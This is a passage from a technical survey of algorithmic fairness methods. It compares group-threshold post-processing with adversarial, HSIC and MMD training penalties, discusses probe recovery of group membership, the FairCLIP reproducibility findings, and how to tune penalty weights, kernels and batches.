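To correct the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which resets a model's group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a gap of 0.30, while a model trained for fairness has 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy to only 80%, its scores are probably worse than the ordinary model's, and adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds to reach a gap of 0.05 should give higher accuracy than the fair model has. If unprocessing raises the fair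 model's accuracy to 83%, training for fairness has produced better scores, and the fair model is the better one to post-process.

The main experiments used five prediction tasks from an American census survey, such as income, employment and health insurance coverage, each with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people. The sensitive attribute was race, with four groups. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 with each of 20 methods, using randomly chosen settings. They then repeated the tasks with only the two largest groups and added a survey of medical expenditure, which brought the total to 11,000 models across 11 scenarios and six data sets.

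In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, selected the most accurate one, and found its best thresholds for each permitted gap. They then measured the results on separate test data. In every scenario, this model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

Training for fairness still had some value. On three of the five main tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Two of these models used a pre-processing step that removes correlation with the group, and the third used an in-training method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain some of this advantage, since one in-training method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

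On all five tasks, the selected model used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Gradient boosting performs very well on tabular data, and Cruz and Hardt think its scores there are probably close to the true probabilities. They did not test images or text, where a model's scores may be further from the true probabilities. They also studied only error-rate parity, not demographic parity.

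Their selection of in-training methods was also narrow. They tested exponentiated gradient, which produces a random mixture of classifiers trained with different error weights; grid search, which picks one classifier from a set trained with different error weights; and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting. They tested no adversarial, HSIC or MMD method. Hardt and colleagues' theorem also applies to classifiers trained with those methods, but it does not establish that real scores are accurate enough for adjusted thresholds to match those classifiers.

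### Images and language models

Sakata and Fukuchi included images in their tests. They compared thresholds for demographic parity with two in-training methods, EPO and FairBiNN, neither of which is an adversarial, HSIC or MMD method. They summarized each trade-off curve with two areas. The hypervolume is larger when a method's best results are better. The inverted hypervolume is larger when some settings give poor results, so lower values are better. These are averages over five runs, with the hypervolume first and the inverted hypervolume second:

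| Data set | Group thresholds | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.38 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.89 / 0.26 |
| Adult | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.35 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.22 |

Adjusting thresholds gave the fewest poor results on all four data sets, but at least one in-training method had a higher hypervolume on every data set except Adult. The differences on COMPAS are about as large as the variation between runs. The results on faces suggest that Cruz and Hardt's finding may not extend to images. However, Sakata and Fukuchi did not unprocess the models, so some of the differences may come from the underlying scores.

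Their own method combines the two approaches. It trains a representation to predict well and also moves scores that lie between the ordinary threshold and the fairest one towards the fairest one. It then applies group thresholds to make the remaining adjustment. This gave a higher hypervolume than ordinary thresholds on all four data sets, for example 0.82 instead of 0.73 on CelebA.

Post-processing is also attractive for closed language models, whose users can see the outputs but cannot change the weights. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) asked language models, including GPT-4o, to estimate the probabilities of each label and each group, and used the estimates as inputs to small classifiers. One of these, MinDiff, trained a network with one hidden layer using an MMD penalty. Another, LinearPost, is a post-processing method that applies a linear rule to the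 estimated probabilities.

Neither classifier received the true group label at prediction time. Across five data sets, the fairness methods generally gave better trade-offs than no correction, but Xian and colleagues do not say whether MinDiff or LinearPost is better overall. MinDiff was an add-on in this comparison, since the language model never changed.

### When thresholds made disparities worse

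Post-processing can also fail in practice. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied ThresholdOptimizer, from the Fairlearn software package, to models in eight evaluations that ranged from criminal justice to farm lending. The tool reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it originally exceeded 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was originally below 5 points.

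The five failures at large gaps have technical explanations. Four involved very small groups. The COMPAS test data, for instance, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could change a group's positive rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the gap shrank in all four cases.

In the fifth case, the tool chose thresholds using the same students that a random forest was trained on. The forest had memorized those students, so its scores for them poorly predicted its scores for new ones, and the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. With thresholds chosen on held-out students, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems by using separate validation data and very large samples.

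The small gaps that widened did so by 0.1 to 2.2 points. The largest increase was in farm lending, where the gap between types of business rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The share of businesses that the model predicted would default also rose, from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type, although only 5% actually defaulted. Narla set the tool to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight and so favours predicting more defaults when defaults are rare. The study had no comparison that could separate the effect of this setting from that of the fairness constraint.

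### Using the group label at decision time

Group thresholds require each person's group label when the decision is made. An organisation may not have these labels, or the law may forbid using them, as in Grari and colleagues' example of insurance premiums. The rules vary by country and type of decision. A model trained with a dependence penalty can run without the labels, which is a major reason to prefer such penalties.

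If the group label is missing, a model can estimate it. LinearPost in effect adjusts each person's threshold according to the estimated probability that they belong to each group. Xian and colleagues found that removing the group estimates made the results worse in nearly all cases. COMPAS was one exception, probably because the language models' answers were a weak guide to race in that dataset. A classifier built on those answers had a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. But estimating the label may not satisfy a law that forbids its use.

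Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley raise a similar objection to training-time methods in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). They argue that a model trained with group labels but run without them still treats groups differently, though indirectly, when other inputs act as proxies for the group.

Wilms and Heitz examined PF-SMG, an in-training method that never received the group label as an input, on the Adult data. When PF-SMG reduced the parity gap to 5 points, the resulting model behaved as if it had a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other. It had learned to approximate group thresholds from the remaining inputs.

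Explicit group thresholds on an ordinary logistic regression gave clearly better trade-offs than PF-SMG in the same test. However, the logistic regression was more accurate even when neither method tried to reduce the gap and both groups had the same threshold. Part of the thresholds' lead therefore came from a better underlying model, and comparing methods whose underlying models differ is the second error that Cruz and Hardt describe. Wilms and Heitz also used the test data to pick the best of 10,000 pairs of thresholds, which slightly favours the thresholds.

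Working through proxies can also change the order of people within a group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes an admissions model that achieves parity by favouring fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. Suppose a woman in machine learning has a score of 0.60 and a woman in human-computer interaction has 0.50. If the model subtracts 0.10 in the first field and adds 0.10 in the second, the woman in machine learning ranks below the other because she chose a field that is unusual for her group, and men in human-computer interaction benefit. Lowering the threshold for all women would preserve the order.

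Lipton and colleagues also find that using a separate threshold for each group is the optimal way to reduce the parity gap. A model trained without the group label can nearly match this if its other inputs identify the group almost perfectly. It is more likely to reorder people within a group when those inputs only roughly predict membership. Post-processing for equalized odds can also reorder people, because it may decide some cases at random and so accept one applicant while rejecting a higher-scoring one from the same group.

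Wilms and Heitz also raise a legal question that they leave open. If separate thresholds count as discrimination, should a model that learns to imitate them without the label count too?

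## Does a small penalty mean the dependence is gone?

A penalty near zero at the end of training suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model no longer depends on group membership. The value comes from one particular adversary or kernel, applied to the training data and sometimes to a quantity other than the final decision. Dependence can remain because the adversary was weak, the model memorized its training labels, or the penalty measured the wrong quantity. In at least one case, adding the penalty seems to have changed almost nothing.

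### A beaten adversary may be a weak one

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much demographic information an adversary can miss. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the mood of emojis deleted from the text or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the tweet's author's race, gender or age from the network's internal representation. Each data set had equal numbers in both groups, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. After training, they froze the network and trained a probe, a new model with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets.

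In the test with emojis and race, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which looks like complete success. The probe was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The other tests had similar results:

| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy without an adversary (%) | Probe accuracy with an adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
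| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing in the first test, but only about a sixth for gender. The probe probably did better than an identical adversary because the adversary was trained against a network that kept changing, while the probe was trained on a fixed one.

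These accuracies can be converted into parity gaps. With groups of equal size, a probe that is right 56% of the time scores 0.12 on the scale that Madras and colleagues use. Accepting only the people whom the probe places in one group would therefore produce a parity gap of 12 points. At 63.1% accuracy, the gap would be 26 points.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units, compared with the probe's 300, raising the penalty weight, and training several adversaries at once from different starting points. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed all the information about group membership. At penalty weights above 5, training became too unstable for the model to learn the main task.

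Those experiments used small recurrent networks, but newer methods also leave information about group membership behind. Shkabrii and colleagues froze models trained on the Adult census data and fitted two probes, one linear and one with two hidden layers, to the numbers that each model's output layer receives. Random guessing would again score 50%.

| Method | Parity gap (points) | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
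|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.4 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6.1 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| HSIC on the predictions | 1.9 | 72.0 | 78.6 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 3.7 | 68.9 | 79.3 |
| FairSplit | 1.0 | 60.5 | 78.5 |

All four fairness methods cut the parity gap by more than two-thirds, yet the nonlinear probe identified a person's sex about as well as before. Adversarial debiasing even made sex easier for the linear probe to recover. This may be because a network without the group label has to infer the group from other inputs before it can cancel the average difference between groups. Zhang and colleagues' model used the label itself to cancel that difference.

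### When recoverability matters

Group information that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions matters mainly when someone else will use the representation. A balanced accuracy of 78.5% in predicting group membership means that a buyer of FairSplit's representation could build a classifier with a parity gap of 57 points.

A buyer with no such intention may get a much smaller gap between groups. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a representation to predict whether a celebrity has high cheekbones, using image features from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They then trained a new linear output layer on it to predict whether the person is young, with no fairness penalty and no gender labels. The parity gap between men and women was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for an ordinary representation, although average precision fell from 96.5 to 93.1. Features from two other image models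 gave similar results.

A nonlinear probe could still identify gender from the same cheekbone representation with 97% accuracy, so a buyer who trained a nonlinear output network might get less of the benefit.

When the aim is to keep the attribute private, being able to recover it is itself a harm. FairSplit's Sensitive Space keeps the group information, so the method is unsuitable for that purpose unless the owner protects the model.

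### Parity on the training data may not carry over

A network large enough to memorize its training data will eventually give everyone in that data with Y = 1 a score near 1, in every group. An MMD penalty for equal opportunity and its gradient are then both close to zero, so the penalty has almost no effect on training. The network still makes mistakes on new people, and it may make far more of them in one group.

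Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, call this an "illusion of fairness". They studied MinDiff, but the argument applies to any penalty on differences in error rates. For instance, a score that always equals the true label gives no extra information about group membership to an adversary that already receives the label. Penalties for demographic parity do not vanish in this way, because a model that gets every label right still has a parity gap equal to the base-rate gap.

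Their main test used photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognize blond hair, and the aim was to miss blond men no more often than blond women. Blond people make up 15% of the data, and only 6% of them are men. The researchers varied the network's width, meaning the number of channels in its first block. Networks with a width of about 11 or more could fit the training labels perfectly. These are averages over ten runs, with a MinDiff weight of 1.5:

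| Width | Fits training labels perfectly | Gap in miss rates without MinDiff (points) | Gap with MinDiff (points) | Test error without MinDiff (%) | Test error with MinDiff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

In the networks that could memorize the data, both the task loss and the gap on the training photographs reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, but the gap on new photographs stayed above 40 points. MinDiff clearly helped only the narrowest network in the table, and still left a gap of 37 points there. The pattern was sharper on bird photographs where the sensitive attribute was the background, land or water. MinDiff substantially reduced the gap in small models but had no effect on those that fitted the training data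 perfectly.

The remedy is to keep the task loss above zero. Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data begins to rise, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Flooding replaces the task loss L with |L − b| + b, where b is a chosen floor. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.08 becomes 0.12, so gradient descent raises L towards 0.1 and the fairness penalty remains effective.

To compare these remedies, Veldanda and colleagues chose group-specific thresholds on validation data that kept the gap in miss rates to at most 10 points, and then measured the test error. The widest network gave these results:

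| Training method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.76 |
| MinDiff alone | 6.07 |
| MinDiff and weight decay | 5.08 |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 4.70 |
| MinDiff and flooding | 4.67 |

MinDiff alone was slightly worse than adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary model. Combining MinDiff with early stopping or flooding was better than both, but the comparison didn't include either regularizer without MinDiff, so the regularizers may account for much of the improvement.

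Stronger weight decay raised the error to 6.57%, and early stopping gave 6.80% when the validation loss included the fairness penalty. On the bird photographs, flooding helped only a little, while early stopping and weight decay worked well. Smaller batches helped only networks that were just about large enough to fit the training data.

### The penalty may measure something other than the target

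A penalty can also be a poor match for the kind of fairness that its user wants. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, consider models that predict a quantity, such as a salary. Their target is mean demographic parity, which Li and colleagues call parity in expectation: the average prediction must not depend on S. They measure departures from it by

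DPVar = Var(E[f(X) | S])

This is the variance in the predictions that S can explain, and it is 0.0225 for the eight loan applicants. Li and colleagues' normalized HSIC penalty also measures this variance when its kernel on S is flexible enough.

HSIC with linear kernels can be zero when DPVar is not, as in the example with people aged 20, 50 and 80. By contrast, a penalty on every kind of dependence also penalizes differences in the spread of predictions, which mean parity allows, so it may reduce accuracy without improving mean parity.

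Penalizing DPVar directly requires the average prediction at each value of S. This is easy with two groups, but with ten continuous attributes hardly any two people share the same values. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore train a second model, h, to predict the first model's output from S. An adversary does the reverse and predicts S from the output. The gradient of DPVar is then

2 × average of (h(S) − μ) × (gradient of f(X))

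where μ is the overall average prediction. For the applicants, h(S) − μ is 0.15 in group A and −0.15 in group B, so training pushes scores down in A and up in B. This method is called functional bilevel optimization (FBO). A second version, iterative differentiation (ITD), instead tracks how several training steps of h respond to changes in the first model.

A simulation with a known answer tested whether each penalty removes what it should. The average of one input rose and fell with S in a wave with no linear trend. The other input had a constant average, but its spread varied with S. In the best linear model, the coefficient on the first input falls from 0.98 with no penalty to 0.49 at a penalty weight of 1, while the coefficient on the second input stays at 2.

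FBO stayed close to the best possible trade-off curve over almost the whole range. ITD moved in the right direction but covered less of the range. Neither the linear HSIC penalty, which could not detect the disparity, nor adversarial debiasing followed the curve.

The results on other data were less one-sided. Petrulionyte and colleagues built a benchmark from 21 public data sets, treating some ordinary numeric inputs as if they were sensitive. ITD most often had the lowest error within a given limit on DPVar. But on data about crime in 1,994 American communities, with ten demographic measures as the sensitive attributes, HSIC did about as well as FBO and ITD over most of the range. HSIC also trained much faster, with a median time of 0.58 seconds, compared with 9.40 for FBO and 46.57 for ITD.

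The HSIC method in these tests was the direct solution from Pérez-Suay and colleagues, which used linear kernels and a linear model. FBO and ITD trained neural networks on the benchmark and the crime data, so some of their advantage on the benchmark may come from the more flexible model. The simulation shows a weakness of linear kernels rather than of HSIC in general, because a Gaussian kernel on S could have detected the wave. The researchers left that kernel out because it would need a matrix of about 4.4 billion entries for the largest data sets.

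DPVar would itself be the wrong target for a lender that accepts everyone above a threshold, because it compares only averages.

### The penalty may not change the decisions

FairCLIP (Luo et al., 2024) adds a fairness penalty when fine-tuning CLIP, a model that scores how similar an image and a text are. The penalty compares the distribution of these scores in each group with the distribution over everyone. It uses the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly how far the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. Luo and colleagues reported that FairCLIP made the detection of glaucoma, an eye disease, both fairer and more accurate.

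Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the experiments and could not confirm this. These are their averages over three runs, with race as the sensitive attribute:

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn distance for Black patients | 12,182 | 31 |
| Parity gap (points) | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Chance that a positive case outranks a negative one (%) | 70.1 | 66.3 |

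The penalty almost eliminated the distance, but the parity gap grew. The gap's standard deviation was about 6 points in both cases, so the increase could be due to chance. The gap fell for ethnicity and preferred language, but those decreases could also be due to chance, and predictions became less accurate there too.

The likely explanation is that the penalty and the diagnosis use different similarity scores. In training, CLIP compares each eye scan with the patient's clinical notes. To make a diagnosis, it compares the scan with the phrases "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma" and picks the closer one. Scans can match their notes equally well in every group while the choice between the two phrases still depends on group membership.

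Bakker and colleagues also found that the original code did not follow the published formula and chose the best model using the test data, which tends to inflate results. Their own version, which follows the formula, brought no consistent improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. On a second data set, where the task was to predict gender from face photographs, the original method reduced the parity gap between races only from 22.7 to 22.4 points.

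They then replaced the Sinkhorn distance with MMD, using either a Gaussian or a Laplace kernel. This time even the penalty hardly moved, despite weights of 200 and 500. With the Gaussian kernel, the distance for Black patients was 0.0015 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0014 with the penalty. This may be partly because they chose settings by accuracy alone, without favoring those that reduced the distance. The result is little evidence about MMD penalties on scores that directly determine a decision, but it shows that a small final value is meaningless without the value for an ordinary model.

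### How to check a trained model

A sound check uses data from people whose data was not used for training or choosing settings, and it also tests an ordinary model on the same people for comparison. The smallest relevant group in the sample must be large enough. If the celebrity test set of 19,962 photographs has the same proportions as the full data, it includes only about 180 photographs of blond men. A miss rate of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and adding photographs of other people would not reduce it.

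The check should also cover every threshold that the model's users might choose. Shkabrii and colleagues report these parity gaps on the Adult data, in percentage points:

| Method | Threshold of 0.5 | Average over thresholds | Worst threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.4 | 18.7 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 6.1 | 7.7 | 16.7 |
| HSIC on the predictions | 1.9 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 3.7 | 5.2 | 15.0 |
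| FairSplit | 1.0 | 2.4 | 19.8 |

FairSplit had the smallest gap at a threshold of 0.5 and on average across thresholds, but at its worst threshold it had the largest gap of the four fairness methods. Its scores clustered in a narrow range below 0.5, where a small shift in the threshold changes the decision for many people. A lender that might lower its threshold into that range would be safer with the HSIC penalty on the predictions.

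If other people will use the representation, or if the group must stay secret, the check also needs probes. These should be nonlinear, larger than the adversary used in training, and trained only after the model is frozen. When base rates differ between groups, a probe can guess the group by working out the true label. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this by giving the probe equal numbers from each group within each label. A probe that beats guessing on new people shows that the representation still contains group information, but if it fails, a stronger probe might still succeed.

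## How the methods are tuned

A penalty can also fail because of its settings. The most important is the penalty weight λ (α in Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method). Too low a weight leaves the dependence in place, and too high a weight makes the scores useless. No single value suits every method or data set. Shkabrii and colleagues tuned several methods on four data sets and chose these weights:

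| Method | Adult census | Celebrity photographs | Faces by age band | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1 |
| HSIC on the predictions | 70 | 50 | 300 | 200 |
| FairSplit (HSIC on the Fair Space) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Weights can't be compared across methods because the penalties have different units. Even within adversarial debiasing, the chosen weight was ten times higher on the census data than on the celebrity photographs.

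A higher weight does not improve every fairness measure. On the celebrity photographs, raising FairSplit's weight lowered the parity gap, but past the chosen value the gaps in error rates grew slightly.

### Schedules and warm-up

Adversarial training has more settings than a kernel penalty because two networks learn at once. Zhang and colleagues escaped poor solutions by increasing α as √t, where t counts the training steps, and shrinking the classifier's step size in proportion to 1/t. The adversarial part of each update is then proportional to √t × 1/t = 1/√t. It shrinks, but more slowly than the task part. Relative to the first step, and with gradients of constant size, the values are:

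| Training step | α | Task part of the update | Adversarial part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

In a run of 10,000 steps, the first 1,000 account for 76% of the task movement but only 31% of the adversarial movement, so the classifier learns mostly the task at first and mostly fairness later. These proportions are approximate for Zhang and colleagues' experiments, because Adam, their optimizer, also rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients. If α grew while the step size stayed fixed, the adversarial part would grow without limit and training would diverge.

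Pretraining is a simpler way to prioritize the task. Shkabrii and colleagues trained every fairness method on the task loss alone for the first 50 of 150 steps, then added the penalty and restarted the optimizer and its learning-rate schedule. In their preliminary experiments, this worked better than applying the penalty from the start. Training the adversary briefly on the frozen classifier before adding the penalty also makes sense, because an untrained adversary's gradients carry little information about the group.

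### The adversary's speed and size

The classifier and the adversary can have separate learning rates. If the adversary's rate is too low, it stays fitted to scores that the classifier no longer produces. If the rate is too high, the adversary's training may become unstable.

Updating the adversary several times for each classifier update also helps it keep up. This brings the adversary closer to its best response but takes more computation. Edwards and Storkey's experience also suggests that too good an adversary gives weak gradients. Zhang and colleagues updated the adversary once per step and did not test other ratios.

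Their small adversary for equalized odds converts the score to log-odds, multiplies by 1 + |c|, where c is a learned number, and converts the result back to a score. With a multiplier of 10, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02, so the adversary can respond to something close to the final decision. The added 1 keeps the multiplier away from zero, where every score would become 0.5 and the adversary might get stuck making predictions that don't depend on the classifier's score.

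A larger adversary can detect more kinds of dependence but is harder to train. The Fairlearn package includes Zhang and colleagues' method, and its guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, reports that networks with one hidden layer were easier to train than deeper ones on some tabular data. The adversary in the guide's examples has only three hidden units.

### Divergence, collapse and stalling

Fairlearn's guide warns of three common failures. In divergence, the weights or losses grow out of control, often because the learning rate is too high. In mode collapse, the classifier makes the same prediction for everyone. With diminishing gradients, the classifier stops improving because the adversary has become too good relative to it. The guide recommends a low, possibly decaying learning rate, balanced losses and frequent checks on validation data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing*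 page also recommends scheduling the learning rate carefully.

The adversary can also stop learning, which looks the same as successful debiasing. Freezing the classifier and training the adversary for longer helps to distinguish the two, because if the adversary's loss falls, the classifier's scores still contain information about the group.

Fairlearn's examples on the Adult data show how much the settings matter. With mostly default settings, the model predicted high incomes for 2% of women and 52% of men, a gap more than twice as large as an ordinary classifier's on the same data.

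A second example sets α to 0.3√t and lowers the learning rate by 0.5% at each step. It stops training when the parity gap is below 3 points, accuracy is above 80%, and the positive rate is between 1% and 99%. The last condition guards against mode collapse, since a constant prediction has no parity gap. Fairlearn has published results from two versions of this example with nearly identical code:

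| Version | Women predicted to have high incomes | Men predicted to have high incomes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, user guide | 26% | 13% | 80.1% |
| Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* | 7% | 10% | 80.6% |

The gap is 13 points in one version and 3 in the other, and it runs in opposite directions.

In the second version, training stopped when the measured gap was 0.35 points, but the gap on the test data was 3.3 points. The classifier had been trained on fewer than half of the training examples by then, so memorization cannot explain the difference, and it is too large to be chance. The measurement during training may have been faulty. Because a stopping rule depends on this measurement, the gap is worth recalculating separately on held-out data.

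### Bandwidth and kernel family

For kernel penalties, the bandwidth sets the distance at which two scores count as different. At a bandwidth of 0.01, no two of the eight loan applicants' scores count as similar. MMD² is 0.5, and small changes in the scores barely change it, so the gradient is practically zero. At a bandwidth of 10, all the scores count as similar. MMD² is about 0.0009, which is the squared gap in means divided by the squared bandwidth, so the Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one. Changing the bandwidth also changes the size of the penalty, so one should tune it together with λ.

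Prost and colleagues tried a range of bandwidths for their MMD penalty on the Adult data, at three penalty weights. Narrow kernels reduced accuracy sharply, and the gap in false positive rates was smallest at intermediate bandwidths. In the notation used here, the best bandwidths were between about 0.07 and 0.35, close to the standard deviation of the scores. They suggest starting from this standard deviation on other data, but did not test that. For the eight applicants, the starting value would be 0.27.

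Distances between internal representations grow with the number of dimensions. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore divide the squared distance by that number before applying the Gaussian kernel. They tested several kernels on the celebrity photographs while keeping all other settings fixed:

| Kernel | Bandwidth | Parity gap (points) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | | 52.8 | 84.5 |
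| Gaussian | 2 | 24.7 | 80.8 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 19.9 | 80.7 |
| Gaussian | 4 | 19.9 | 81.0 |
| Gaussian | 5 | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| Matérn | 5 | 18.6 | 80.5 |
| Laplacian | 5 | 35.4 | 78.1 |

Gaussian kernels reduced the gap by 53% to 65% over a fivefold range of bandwidths, so the bandwidth did not need precise tuning. The Matérn kernel, another smooth function of distance, did about as well. The Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak at zero distance, reduced the gap by only 33% and gave less accurate predictions. It might do better with a bandwidth and penalty weight tuned for it. Prost and colleagues found little difference between Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, but they applied them to single scores instead of representations with hundreds of dimensions.

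### Normalization and computing cost

Normalizing the penalty changes its scale, and so the useful range of λ. For the eight applicants, the linear HSIC is 0.0056. Dividing it by the product of the variances of the score and S gives the squared correlation, 0.30. A weight of 1 on the squared correlation therefore adds as much to the total loss as a weight of 53 on plain HSIC. This may partly explain why FairSplit, which uses a normalized HSIC, needed much lower weights than the HSIC penalty on predictions.

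Normalizing by the variance of the scores also prevents training from lowering the penalty just by moving the scores closer together. Halving the distances between all scores reduces the linear HSIC by three-quarters without changing anyone's rank, but the squared correlation, which is normalized, stays the same. However, when scores are nearly constant, their variance is close to zero, and dividing by it can make training unstable.

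The kernel calculation itself is cheap for ordinary batches. It compares every pair of people, which means about 16,000 entries for a batch of 128 and a million for a batch of 1,024. Shkabrii and colleagues measured these training times:

| Method | Adult census (seconds) | Celebrity photographs (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.4 | 27.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 10.6 | 28.6 |
| HSIC on the predictions | 11.9 | 28.4 |
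| FairSplit | 13.9 | 32.3 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 16.6 | 35.5 |

Most of FairSplit's extra time on the photographs went into one initial pass over the data to set the mask, while the HSIC and mask updates added only about 3%. Searching for good settings takes far longer, because even six penalty weights and three bandwidths, with five random seeds for each combination, require 90 training runs.

### Why small batches push scores together

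Small batches can make a kernel penalty harmful even when there is nothing to correct. Suppose a batch of 64 people includes three members of a minority, and scores have the same distribution in both groups. The true MMD² is zero. But the usual estimate, which Prost and colleagues use, includes each person's similarity to themselves, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel. Let κ be the average similarity between two different people. The expected values of the three averages are:

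- within the minority, where 3 of the 9 pairs are self-pairs: (3 + 6κ)/9 = κ + (1 − κ)/3
- within the majority, where 61 of the 61² pairs are self-pairs: κ + (1 − κ)/61
- between the groups, where there are no self-pairs: κ

Putting these into the formula for MMD² gives

expected MMD² = (1/3 + 1/61)(1 − κ) ≈ 0.35(1 − κ)

For scores spread like those of the eight applicants and a bandwidth of 0.4, κ is about 0.70, so the estimate averages about 0.10. This is nearly as large as the applicants' own corrected value of 0.11, even though their groups differ by 0.30 in mean score.

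The only part of this expression that training can change is κ. Gradient descent therefore lowers the penalty by making people's scores more similar. For a Gaussian kernel, the similarity between scores a and b changes with a at the rate

∂k(a, b)/∂a = −k(a, b) × (a − b)/σ²

This is negative when a is above b and positive when a is below b. Raising the similarity moves all the scores closer together, and if nothing opposed this, the predictor would become constant. The model loses accuracy without becoming fairer.

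The effect is strongest for the minority. On average, a minority member's similarity to other people has a weight in the estimate of 4/9 from pairs within the group and −6/9 from pairs between groups, which add up to −2/9. The total for a majority member is −2/61², about 400 times smaller in magnitude. If the inputs reveal group membership, training can therefore compress the minority's scores the most and make them less informative.

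Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias from both the estimate and its gradient. But three people form only three distinct pairs, so the estimate is noisy. The estimate also requires at least two people from each group. If the minority is 5% of the population, about one in six random batches of 64 will have fewer than two minority members.

Group-balanced batches reduce both the noise and the bias. With 32 people from each group, even the usual estimate has a bias of only (1/32 + 1/32) × 0.30, or about 0.02. TensorFlow's version of MinDiff makes balancing easy because it calculates the penalty from two separate data sets, one for each group, alongside the ordinary training data. The drawback is that members of a small group are repeated often, which makes memorization more likely. If there are only 500 minority members and each batch uses 32, each person appears about once every 16 batches.

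HSIC has the same problem because, with two groups, it is proportional to MMD² within each batch. An adversary depends less on any single batch because its weights retain what it learned from earlier batches.

### Missing and wrong group labels

Wrong group labels do more damage than missing ones. Shkabrii and colleagues removed or randomly flipped some of the gender labels for the celebrity photographs, without changing FairSplit's settings. When a label was missing, they still used the photograph for the main task but left it out of the terms that need the group. The parity gaps, in percentage points, were:

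| Share of labels affected | Labels missing | Labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| 70% | 46.5 | not tested |

Ordinary training had a gap of 52.8 points. Compared with this baseline, FairSplit kept about 70% of its benefit when 30% of the labels were missing, but lost all of it when 30% were wrong. Having 10% wrong was about as bad as having 30% missing, so deleting doubtful labels can be better than using them.

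Wrong group labels weaken the penalty. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a weight about six times as high might restore some of the benefit, but it would also amplify chance differences. Errors in real data are harder to correct because they are rarely random. For example, a lender that infers race from surnames and addresses will make more mistakes for some people than for others. Deleting the uncertain cases could leave an unrepresentative sample.

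### Choosing the penalty weight

A sound way to choose λ has five steps:

1. Before training, choose a fairness measure, a performance measure and the lowest acceptable performance.
2. Train an ordinary model and a series of penalized models with weights such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Extend the range until the highest weight gives unacceptable performance.
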